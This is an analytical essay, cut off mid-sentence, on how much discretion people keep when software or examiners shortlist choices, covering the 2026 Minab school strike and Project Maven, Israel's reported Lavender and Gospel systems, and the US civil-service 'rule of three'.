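Staff had finished much of the work on fixed targets, such as bases, before the war started. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, described a target list that the United States has compiled over decades. CENTCOM maintains it, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Albergotti adds that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed ones it has already identified. With a standing list, planners can open a war by striking hundreds of sites in a day without having to find any of them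 that day, but some of the entries are old.

### How the school stayed on the list

One entry was probably a complex in Minab belonging to the naval forces of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's military. The school had once been part of the complex, but by the time of the war it had its own entrance and was walled off from the rest. Both changes were visible in satellite images, but a reviewer had to compare new images with old ones to notice them.

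Senator Kaine's office (2026) released a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the "preselected lists of targets" for the first strikes. The letter cites public reporting that at least one analyst raised concerns about the site as early as 2019. It also refers to allegations that the military had relied on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) information that showed the building as part of a military base.

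The analyst's concern never reached the commanders. Shafirko (2026), summarising a Bloomberg report for the Russian state outlet Vesti, explains that the analyst had recorded the changes in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official database the United States uses to select targets. The correct information was therefore in the American intelligence system for at least six years without changing the list.

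Warnings in the databases that some of the intelligence was old gave staff another chance to catch the mistake. CNN reported in July 2026 that senior commanders had bypassed these warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the warnings were repeated and called for staff to verify the intelligence again.

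A planner learns from this kind of warning only that nobody has checked the entry recently, not what is wrong with it. A commander needs to know this before relying on the entry. Here people overrode a correct warning from a computer system, whereas the more familiar worry about military AI is that people will accept a wrong recommendation.

Reviewers would normally have checked the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If reviewers notice something odd, they commonly have software compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Military experts told Albergotti it was unclear whether anyone had requested this comparison for Minab. A reviewer who had only the old description would have seen a building in a military compound, as expected, and would have had little reason to request one.

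Public sources would have revealed the mistake. The school had a colourful website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Even a reviewer with 14 minutes for each target could have found it, but only by searching for a school at a site listed as a base.

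The weapons seem to have worked as intended. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that the attackers had used highly accurate guided munitions and that the damage did not come from stray weapons. Satellite images show at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres through the compound and the school. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into four elements. The attackers carried out one of these, individuation, well, because they hit a building they meant to hit. The failures were in assessing whether the information was reliable and in deciding whether the building was a military objective.

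### The staff who work on civilian harm

The Pentagon had also been cutting staff who work to reduce civilian harm. In March 2025 it moved to close its civilian-harm office and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained forces and studied past mistakes. Two weeks after the Minab strike, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called for reform and said that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

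It is hard to know whether a full staff would have caught this error. Specialists who map schools and hospitals before a campaign might have found the school's website. But if they had relied on the official database, they would have seen the same outdated entry, without the analyst's note.

O'Connor mentions that press reports, citing US officials, have given over-reliance on AI as one of the causes of the strike. Some staff reportedly expected the software to reveal outdated intelligence. This expectation is dangerous even if the software is good, because if reviewers assume that the software checks for old intelligence while its operators assume that reviewers do, nobody may check.

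Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features to prevent such harm, so they don't get them. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up that type of error. He thought that whether anyone checked the result afterwards mattered more than whether a human or a machine made the decision.

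### Death tolls and inquiries

Sources differ on the number of deaths. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed and at least 95 wounded at the school and a pharmacy beside it. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) gives the figure from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran as at least 156, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives it as 157. O'Connor also gives 156, including 120 children. Kalinin's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, written for the Ukrainian magazine Focus, gives at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults, the basis for the total of 182 in early coverage such as KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

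The Pentagon had still not released the findings of its inquiry on 26 November 2026, when O'Connor's article appeared. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible and that outdated targeting data might have caused the mistake. The Washington Post (2026) likewise reported a probable intelligence error on the target list. These reports contradicted President Trump, who had suggested that Iran might be to blame.

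The US military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit, according to a US official who spoke to the Associated Press (2026). Within a week, analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, which determine whether a strike hit its target and what it damaged. At the average pace, the United States would have struck about 3,500 targets by then, and many of them may have come from the same list.

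The third stage is a full review of the imagery and other intelligence, usually by the DIA. Cohen's sources said that commanders almost always order this review right after a noteworthy strike, but that it had not begun by early July. A US official replied that an independent investigation had replaced it and that the two could not run at the same time. The investigating general submitted a report in April to CENTCOM, which kept it for further examination. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

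CENTCOM also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from their interviews. The sources thought that commanders who were still ordering strikes could have used this information to avoid similar mistakes. Feedback needs to arrive sooner in a faster campaign, because commanders strike more targets during each day of delay, and the list may contain more errors of the same kind.

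In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings from the probe of the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Trump told Fox News that month that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report.

In September, the UN mission rejected the possibility that the school was hit by accident in an attack on the base next door, according to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

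Anzalone writes that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building". This is compatible with the reports of outdated intelligence, because planners can deliberately target a building while believing it is something else. The strike may still have been unlawful, since anyone who plans an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target. Commanders who bypassed a warning that the intelligence was old would find it hard to argue that checking was not feasible, especially since the building had stood there for years and the United States chose when to start the war.

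### Whether Maven recommended the school

Less than three weeks after the strike, Albergotti's sources said it resulted from human error. American officials had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images, they said, and analysts had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can take in far more information than human-led systems.

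Later reporting described a larger role for the software. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. In October, retired general David Petraeus said that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision.

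These accounts may all be true, depending on what "recommended" means. If a computer-vision model picked out the building as a new target, a machine added the school to the list. If the software put forward an entry that people had written, it only selected the school from the list, and people made the mistake about what the building was. The second reading is more likely, because Kaine's letter places the school on lists of verified targets that existed before the strikes. In that case Palantir could truthfully say that the software had worked as designed even if, as Bloomberg's sources said, it had recommended a school.

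Even if Petraeus's belief is correct, it doesn't show that a person exercised much judgement. Someone who approves a recommendation can veto it, but has no reason to if they are shown the same outdated description the software used, and rapid approval leaves little time to look for a reason.

Albergotti's claim that AI would probably have avoided the error is hard to assess. Software that compared old and new images might well have detected the walls and the entrance, but somebody had to request that check. Maven was available and the images existed, yet the school stayed on the list. CENTCOM seems to have drawn a similar lesson. It has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The software therefore checks the list as well as helping people choose from it. This should help with outdated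 images, but an analyst's note will still have no effect if it remains in a separate tool. Jack Shanahan, a retired officer who was Project Maven's founding director according to Albergotti, warned of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs".

An investigator with access to the records could measure the software's contribution with a fixed-list comparison, because the entries on a named list stay on file. Planners who did not know which site was the school could schedule the first day's strikes again from the same list, without Maven's suggestions. If they still included the school, the list and the commanders' orders would explain the outcome. If they postponed or omitted it, Maven's suggestions would have made a difference. The investigator would need to repeat the exercise with several teams, because human planners might also disagree with each other.

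### How much of the list the United States struck

If an armed force strikes every target on a list, the people who wrote the list have chosen which places are hit, leaving the selector to decide only the order and pace. The best evidence on how close the United States came to striking its whole list is from July. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), relaying an Axios report, describes one option raised by CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, which was to attack "the remaining 20%" of the targets the military had identified during Operation Epic Fury, the main campaign. The other 80% had presumably been struck already.

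O'Connor cites the same Axios report for a statement that the list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". In Ynet's fuller account, that remark concerns a separate two-week campaign around the Strait of Hormuz, so it is not evidence about the main list. The 20% figure comes from anonymous sources. Staff added and removed targets during the war, so no single list existed throughout.

Suppose the list was fixed and the selector had to strike a share *s* of it. If *s* is more than half, a new selector could replace at most (1 − *s*)/*s* of the targets the old one chose, because the replacements could come only from the targets the old one left out.

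| Share of the list struck | Largest share of the selection that a new selector could replace |
|---|---|
| 6% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 100% | 0% |

If selectors each chose 80% of the list, any two would agree on at least three-quarters of their targets, however different their rules. A site wrongly on the list would have had an 80% chance of being hit even if the selector had drawn targets at random.

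If the 13,000 targets struck in the first month were 80% of the list, the list had 16,250 entries, and the 1,000 struck on the first day, 28 February, were only 6% of it. Two selectors who each chose 1,000 targets at random from that list would have about 62 in common. Whoever or whatever decided which targets came first therefore had great influence over what was hit that day, even if much less over what was hit by July.

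The share of targets that a new selector could replace is a better guide here than the number of possible selections, because most of the possible selections for the month differ little from one another. On the same assumptions, counting selections would instead suggest that the selector had more discretion over the month (about 11,700 bits) than on the first day (about 5,400 bits).

For many fixed targets, the order of the strikes makes little difference to civilians. A desert bunker has no civilians in it whether it is hit on the first day or the twentieth. The school was an exception. The missile hit on a Saturday morning, when Iranian schools are in session, and killed more than 150 people. A strike at night would still have destroyed the building but might have killed nobody.

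The unstruck fifth of the list, 3,250 entries on the same assumptions, also gave commanders room to avoid the school altogether. If fewer entries than that carried a warning about old intelligence, commanders could have left them all until last and still struck 13,000 targets. This would have caused some delay and perhaps the loss of a few important targets. It would have required a different selection rule, but no new technology and no change to the list. This is the strongest reason not to blame the list alone, and it implicates the commanders who bypassed the warnings as much as the software.

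Nobody outside the military knows how many entries carried such warnings. If most did, skipping them all would have made the campaign much smaller, and the only remedy would have been to check the list before the war.

### Maven's first years in Somalia

One strike is weak evidence of whether software like Maven makes targeting safer or more dangerous in general. Shabibi (2026) tried to answer that question from Maven's early use in *Maven's dawn*. Airwars published the study on 18 November 2026 with The Intercept, which titled its version *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

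Shabibi begins with an October 2019 raid in Syria, where American special forces attacked the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The passengers said they were labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. In this case the software added a candidate target that people would otherwise not have considered, and a person chose to attack it, whereas in Minab people had supplied the candidate years before.

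The statistical part of the study concerns Somalia, where the United States had carried out raids and drone strikes for over a decade, mostly against the insurgent group Al Shabaab. The military introduced Maven at an airbase there in December 2017, according to the journalist Katrina Manson. Its developers had first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts such as Iraq and Afghanistan.

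Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven arrived with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, which can also be used to calculate deaths per strike.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
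| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average death toll per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The larger number of strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. Faster target detection could have contributed to both, but so could a decision in Washington to bomb more.

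Shortly before Maven arrived, Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Looser rules would likely lead to more strikes and more civilian deaths per strike even without AI. The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians, from about 14% to just over 20%, could also be due to chance, because only about nine strikes in the earlier period harmed civilians.

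The study therefore gives little support to the idea that Maven caused the increase, and Shabibi's argument doesn't depend on that idea. His main conclusion is that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, as its advocates claim. The figures support this conclusion, although they can't rule out that deaths would have risen even more without Maven. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes in the same months that did not, but outsiders can't do this because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

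## Israel's Lavender and Gospel, where the machine writes the list

In the American campaign against Iran, people had written most of the target list before Maven helped them work through it. Israel went to war in Gaza after the armed group Hamas led an attack on 7 October 2023 that killed about 1,200 people. Journalists report that in this war, software nominated buildings and people for attack, and officers then approved the nominations. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reply that analysts identified every target and that the software only helped them find information.

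In both accounts, people supplied the category, such as "members of Hamas's military wing". The dispute is about who turned that category into a list of names.

### How Gospel suggests buildings

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, covers buildings and other structures. The IDF (2024) says it combines data from separate datasets and suggests objects more likely to be linked to an armed group. Suppose an informant names a man, an intercepted call places his phone in a certain house, and a drone films men unloading crates there. Three analysts might each see one of these facts, but the software can connect all three to one address. Under IDF rules, an analyst must then examine the suggestion independently, a second intelligence officer must approve it, and a commander decides whether to strike.

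+972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023 with the Hebrew site Local Call, drew on seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said Gospel's recommended targets included the homes of suspected militants, even junior ones. A former officer said that a person looked over each target before an attack but did not need to spend long on it.

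Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the IDF, said the army used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza, but the machine produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the air force had run out of valuable targets after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In the first 35 days of the new war, the air force attacked 15,000 targets, or about 429 a day, and after nearly two months it still had targets left. The slow work of listing targets had limited the bombing in the earlier wars.

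The number of targets also depends on how loosely people define a target. A former intelligence official said that every building in Gaza has something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target can. With a definition that broad, even a perfectly accurate machine would put almost any building on the list.

### How Lavender reportedly scored people

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, describes a program that learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and the smaller Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100, and anyone with a high enough score became a potential target.

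A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating features include changing phones every few months, moving house often and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) calls these proxy features. None of them makes a person a lawful target, but together they may indicate membership of an armed group, which does. But many civilians also move house and change phones during a war.

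| Reported figure | Basis in +972's investigation | IDF position |
|---|---|---|
| About 37,000 people marked | Four sources | No such kill list exists |
| About 20 seconds per check | One officer, "B." | An analyst must examine each target independently |
| About 10% wrongly marked | An army check of several hundred names, according to sources | Lavender cannot be the sole basis for identifying a target |
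| Up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths allowed per junior militant | Two sources, who gave different limits | Commanders assess each strike individually |

The figures of 37,000 names and 90% accuracy are hard to reconcile. If 90% of the names were correct, the list held 33,300 real militants. Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, puts Hamas's military wing at 30,000 to 40,000 members and Islamic Jihad at a few thousand more. At the lower end of that range, Lavender would have had to find practically every militant in Gaza. More likely, the error rate was higher when the list was longest, or the army was using a broader definition of a militant. B. said that 37,000 was the peak and that the total kept changing with the definition.

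The sources also disagree about dates. Some said the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, but another said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. The number of people on the list who were attacked because of their score remains unknown.

### What the Israeli military denies

In a statement The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF denied using any AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. In its longer explanation, last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF still says that Lavender is not a list of people it may attack.

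The paper *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) treats intelligence processing and target nomination as separate uses of decision-support software. The IDF places Lavender in the first group, and +972's sources place it in the second. The IDF denies having a system that tries to predict who is a militant. The best public evidence against that denial is a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their resemblance to known militants, and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." He may have meant a system other than Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decision, but his description is still hard to reconcile with the denial.

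The reports of careless checking rest more heavily on unnamed sources, but they have some support. A Washington Post investigation in December 2024, which the NZ Herald reprinted, drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. According to The Jerusalem Post, it revealed a debate among senior officers about whether the machines' recommendations received enough scrutiny. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems. In 2025 Wolf still regarded the facts as debated and used the reports only as an illustration.

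### The numbers that people set

Even if +972's sources are entirely right, people made the choices that determined how many would die. They decided who counted as a militant, partly through the examples they gave the software. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the examples included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and that this made the program more likely to select civilians with similar patterns of communication.

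People also set the minimum score for becoming a target. B. said they lowered it on days when no one scored high enough, and that superiors were shouting for more targets. When they lowered the minimum, or defined a Hamas operative more broadly, police officers and civil defence workers appeared on the list.

The army also limited how many civilians an attack could kill. B. said the limit for a junior militant was 15 in the first week. It later fell to five, which often ruled out an attack when the whole family was at home, and then rose again. Like the baker's cap on flour orders, this limit removes options before anyone chooses. But it applies to each target separately, so the total number of civilian deaths it permits grows with the list.

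Sources said officers copied names from Lavender's lists into tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted the army when a person entered the family home. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the pace of attacks had dropped. The army could have attacked some of the men away from their families, but the sources said it was easier to find them at home.

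### What happens when the threshold moves

The invented figures below illustrate the effect of changing the threshold. Suppose a million people live in a territory and 20,000 of them are fighters. Software scores everyone, and officers review each person who scores above the threshold. They notice one in five wrongly listed civilians and never reject a fighter.

| Threshold | People listed | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Civilian share | Civilians left after review |
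|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 800 |
| 80 | 20,000 | 14,000 | 6,000 | 30% | 4,800 |
| 70 | 40,000 | 17,000 | 23,000 | 58% | 18,400 |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 adds 5,000 civilians to the list. The officers then make 20,000 decisions and remove only 1,200 civilians. To get back to 800 civilians, they would have to catch 87% of the errors instead of 20%. Whoever changed the threshold therefore has more influence over who is on the final list than all the officers combined.

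The people added at the lower threshold are also more likely to be civilians. At a threshold of 90, one listed person in ten is a civilian, but half of the 10,000 people added at 80 are. An army that tests its software at one threshold and then lowers it no longer knows the error rate. If officers in Gaza did lower Lavender's threshold after checking several hundred names, the 10% figure did not apply to the longer list.

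A high threshold misses many fighters. At 90, the software misses 11,000 of the 20,000. Wolf considers this the central dilemma and argues that a commander has to estimate both kinds of error and weigh them. He treats the choice of threshold as part of the legal duty to verify targets, which in his view covers every stage at which a precaution could keep a civilian from being attacked. Measuring the error rate is then also a precaution, because without it nobody can tell whether a stricter threshold is worth missing more fighters.

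### What a 20-second check can catch

At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour shifts. B. said he used those seconds to check that the target was a man, often by listening to the target's voice. The army assumed that any woman the machine marked was a mistake, because the military wings had no female members.

Wolf distinguishes two ways a person can catch a machine's mistakes. One is to judge from the same data whether the machine's conclusion is plausible, and the other is to test something the machine has not considered. Checking that the target is male is a quick test of the second kind, but it cannot detect a man listed in error. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, all of whom would pass the check.

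Some officers defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time. The first argument has some force, and Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why software must make more false identifications than people do. But while grief is a reason to have software check soldiers' judgments, it does not justify acting on the software's output without human review.

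### Experiments on following a machine's advice

In 2024, the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some could change their answers after receiving advice from a human or an AI aid. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task also affected their responses, as did being told that the aid was highly trained or tested.

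In another 2024 experiment, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, the cognitive scientist Colin Holbrook and his colleagues simulated decisions to kill. Participants briefly saw images of enemies and civilians, then had to say whether one of the images had shown an enemy or a civilian, and whether to attack. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their judgement in most cases, and their performance fell substantially. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time and gives in to 60% of random objections will be right only 46% of the time when the robot objects.

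Neither experiment tested trained analysts who could consult the raw intelligence. Both are closer to a 20-second check than to the procedure the IDF describes, so they are better evidence of what would happen if +972's sources are right than of whether those sources are right.

### Schmitt against Dorsey and Bo

In the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), Schmitt argues that neither tool is inherently unlawful. Analysts who miss a relevant report can cause an attack on the wrong target, and software that gathers the reports reduces that risk. He thinks an army could arguably breach its duty to take feasible precautions in some cases by not using such systems. He has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses the tools, so he relies on media reports, the IDF's explanations and his own experience of targeting.

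He thinks the criticism of the 20-second check takes it somewhat out of context, because reviewing Lavender's output is only one step in a longer process. But he says it is especially troubling if analysts accept whatever the systems produce. He also expects some people to make the opposite mistake, because commanders in particular tend to trust their own judgement over a machine's.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the idea that such software simply aids a human who decides. They argue that speed makes verification less thorough. All the steps may still take place, but staff who have to process ten times as many targets can give each one only a tenth of the time. In a policy note for the Dutch think tank HCSS (2025), Jessica Dorsey adds that such tools may reduce the proportionality assessment to calculation. A standing permission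 to kill up to 15 civilians per junior militant would be an extreme case, because officers would compare two numbers instead of weighing the value of a particular attack against the deaths it would cause.

Both sides agree that someone must really verify the target, so much of their disagreement is about what happens after the first check. Schmitt's longer process helps only if later reviewers can notice what the first one missed. Suppose five reviewers each catch a fifth of the errors they see. About a third of the errors survive all five reviews if their judgements are independent, but four-fifths survive if they all rely on the same file and overlook the same things. +972's sources said that once an officer had confirmed a junior target was a man, the only thing left to examine was the estimate of civilian deaths. If that is true, the later steps did not check his identity again.

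### What a veto over a machine-made list is worth

A reviewer who can only veto names cannot add people the machine left out, but this matters less for a list of people to kill than it does in recruitment. The worst mistake in a kill list is including a civilian, and the reviewer sees that person's name, while leaving out a militant is a military loss. In recruitment, the people wronged are mostly those left off the list, whom the recruiter never sees.

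But the machine can also leave out evidence about the people it does list. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* says such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". Schmitt concedes that the tools narrow the information that reaches an analyst, but says they remove what is apparently irrelevant. If an officer sees that a phone belonged to a militant but not that it has since changed hands, she has no reason to object. She also cannot see whether another target would offer the same military advantage with no family nearby.

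A veto does even less to protect civilians when the army can replace each rejected target. An officer told +972 Magazine that it did not matter if an attack was called off, because there were "another 36,000 waiting". Suppose the army in the invented example uses the threshold of 80 and attacks 1,000 people, replacing everyone the reviewers reject with the next name on the list. Without review, it would target 300 civilians on average. With reviewers who catch one error in five, it would target 255, and with reviewers who catch nine in ten, 41. If it instead raised the threshold to 90 and dropped the review, it would target 100.

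A careful human check can therefore be worth more than a stricter threshold. According to RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI*, the IDF says it aims for a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and an analyst's before a strike. Such a match is good evidence only if the analyst reached her conclusion before seeing Gospel's. An army could measure how much its reviewers contribute in an exercise, by secretly adding known civilians to the list and counting how many the reviewers approve. It could also add people who scored just below the threshold, whom reviewers would otherwise never see.

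## The US civil service rule of three

For well over a century, examiners ranked the applicants for many US government jobs, and an official chose one of the top three. Because people both wrote the list and chose from it, none of the effects of this rule of three come from the speed or opacity of software. Lawyers also had to decide, because of the rule, how short a list can be before choosing from it is no longer a real power.

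### Examiners and the appointing power

By 1871, American politicians were handing out government jobs to their supporters. Department heads, who appointed about 50,000 people, could not know all the applicants, so they relied on recommendations from congressmen who owed favours. President Ulysses Grant convened a commission that year to reform the system. In its report, included in the U.S. Senate's *Message of the President of the United States*, the commission complained that the power of appointment had become "merely approval of selections, which are made by others".

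Some departments already examined candidates under an 1853 law, but only those whom a party had put forward. The commission wanted to let anyone compete and to draw the list from the results. But if the top scorer automatically got the job, the examiners would in effect make the appointment. The Constitution gives that power to the president, with the Senate's consent. It also allows Congress to let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint "inferior" officers, who work under more senior ones. It does not mention examiners, so the commission asked the attorney general, Amos Akerman, whether a binding examination would be valid.

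### Akerman's opinion

Akerman replied on 31 August 1871 that the answer depended on what it means to appoint someone. If appointing means only formally confirming a choice others have made, he reasoned, Congress can prescribe any method of choosing. But if it requires judgement and will, the official must have room to exercise them. Akerman thought appointing did require them, because the framers had given the power to people who would understand public business and suffer from their own bad choices, as a department head does when his clerks are incompetent.

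He saw no difference in principle between a law requiring the president to appoint whoever the examiners ranked first and a law requiring him to appoint John Doe. He also argued that if Congress could force the president to nominate the top scorer, it could force the Senate to consent, which would make consent meaningless.

Akerman did not object to examinations as advice. An official could appoint the top scorer every time, as long as he remained free not to. A binding rule might produce the same appointments, so Akerman's test, like the count of possible selections, concerned what the official was allowed to do.

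Akerman also thought that Congress, or the president with its authority, could restrict the choice to people who had passed an examination, even if the official had no say in who the examiners were, since Congress could require judges to be lawyers. The objection was that if Congress could narrow the field at all, it could keep narrowing it until one person was left. Akerman asked where the narrowing had to stop and wrote, "I confess my inability to answer." But he didn't conclude that there was no limit, since courts also decide whether bail is excessive or a doubt reasonable without an exact line. He assumed that enough people would always qualify to leave ample room for choice.

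### Why three names

Akerman did not give a number, and the commission settled on three, which it considered safely constitutional. It wanted a short list because a longer one would give politicians' favourites more chances. For the same reason, it rejected an examination with an easy pass mark, which it expected to become a formality under political pressure.

The official could choose any of the three candidates for any reason. The commission considered forbidding him to choose for party reasons, but decided that nobody could tell whether he had obeyed. It also thought the ban would be unconstitutional, because if Congress could impose one condition, it could keep adding more until only one candidate was left. The official therefore had what Dworkin calls strong discretion, like a sergeant who may take any five men.

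When there were several vacancies at once, the commission had officials fill them one at a time. After each appointment, the next candidate moved up to make three again, so five vacancies were filled from the top seven candidates. With a separate list of three for each vacancy, an official who took the top name from every list would have appointed the candidates ranked 1st, 4th, 7th, 10th and 13th. The official sees three names for each vacancy under either method, but if the five jobs are identical, separate lists allow 243 different sets of appointees (7.9 bits), while filling the jobs one at a time allows only 21 (4.4 bits).

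State legal authorities set a similar limit. In *People ex rel. Qua v. Gaffney* (1911), New York's Appellate Division cited the earlier case *Balcom v. Mosher* as establishing that a law could make local authorities choose from three eligible people but could not confine them to one. Only a bare majority of the judges had supported the *Balcom* decision. The Ohio Attorney General (1927) advised that officials did not have to make a permanent appointment from a list of fewer than three.

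### Three names out of 200

Suppose 200 people apply for a post and the examiner sends three names to the appointing official. Picking one person out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or 7.64 bits. The examiner's shortlist accounts for log₂(200/3), or 6.06 bits, and the official's choice accounts for the remaining 1.58 bits.

| Names sent forward | Bits decided by the examiner | Bits left to the official | Examiner's share |
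|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.64 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 6.64 | 1.00 | 87% |
| 3 | 6.06 | 1.58 | 79% |
| 10 | 4.32 | 3.32 | 57% |
| 20 | 3.32 | 4.32 | 43% |
| 200 | 0 | 7.64 | 0% |

By this measure the examiner makes 79% of the decision, but the lawyers considered the official's power intact. They did not ask what share of the narrowing the official did. With 2,000 applicants, the examiner's share would be 86%, and a list of three would be just as valid.

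It makes sense to ask instead how many options remain, because if the official receives only one name, somebody else has decided who gets the post. With two names, he can refuse either person. Akerman's John Doe comparison depends on this difference, and it implies that two names would be enough and the third is only a margin of safety. But the power to refuse is limited. The official still cannot appoint any of the other 197 applicants, and an examiner with strange ideas about what makes a good clerk could do more to shape the department than its head.

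The 79% may also exaggerate the examiner's influence. If only 12 of the 200 applicants could do the job, anyone would have rejected the other 188. The examiner's influence then comes only from cutting the 12 to three, which accounts for two of the 3.58 bits needed to choose one person from 12, or 56%.

### Packing a list

Counting every name can also exaggerate the official's power. Suppose an examiner may send forward any three names and wants Adams to get the job. He lists Adams with a convicted embezzler and a man who cannot read. Counting all three names gives the official 1.58 bits of discretion, and the stakes within the list are high, but any sensible official will appoint Adams.

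A fixed-list comparison can help detect packing. If ten officials with different tastes all appoint Adams from the list, the list probably determined their choice. But they might agree because Adams is outstanding, so the tester should also show the officials all 200 applications. If they then choose ten other people, the examiner has packed the list, deliberately or by accident.

The commission's rules required examiners to send forward the three highest scorers in an open competition, so an examiner who wanted to help Adams would have had to falsify the marks or design the examination to suit him. The commission recognised that a powerful patron's only hope would be to corrupt the examiners.

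### From three to many

The rule of three lasted officially for about 135 years, according to *The Rule of …* (2025) by Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring. In 2010 a presidential memorandum told agencies to use category rating instead, in which they sort applicants into broad bands and choose from the top one. Congress then abolished the rule of three in a defence act for the 2019 fiscal year. Agencies must now send forward a "sufficient number" of names, "not less than three", whereas Grant's rules had set three as the maximum ("not exceeding three").

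OPM's *Reinvigorating Merit-Based Hiring Through Candidate Ranking in the Competitive and Excepted Service* (2025), the final rule of 8 September 2025, puts this "rule of many" into practice. An agency can cut off its list in four ways:

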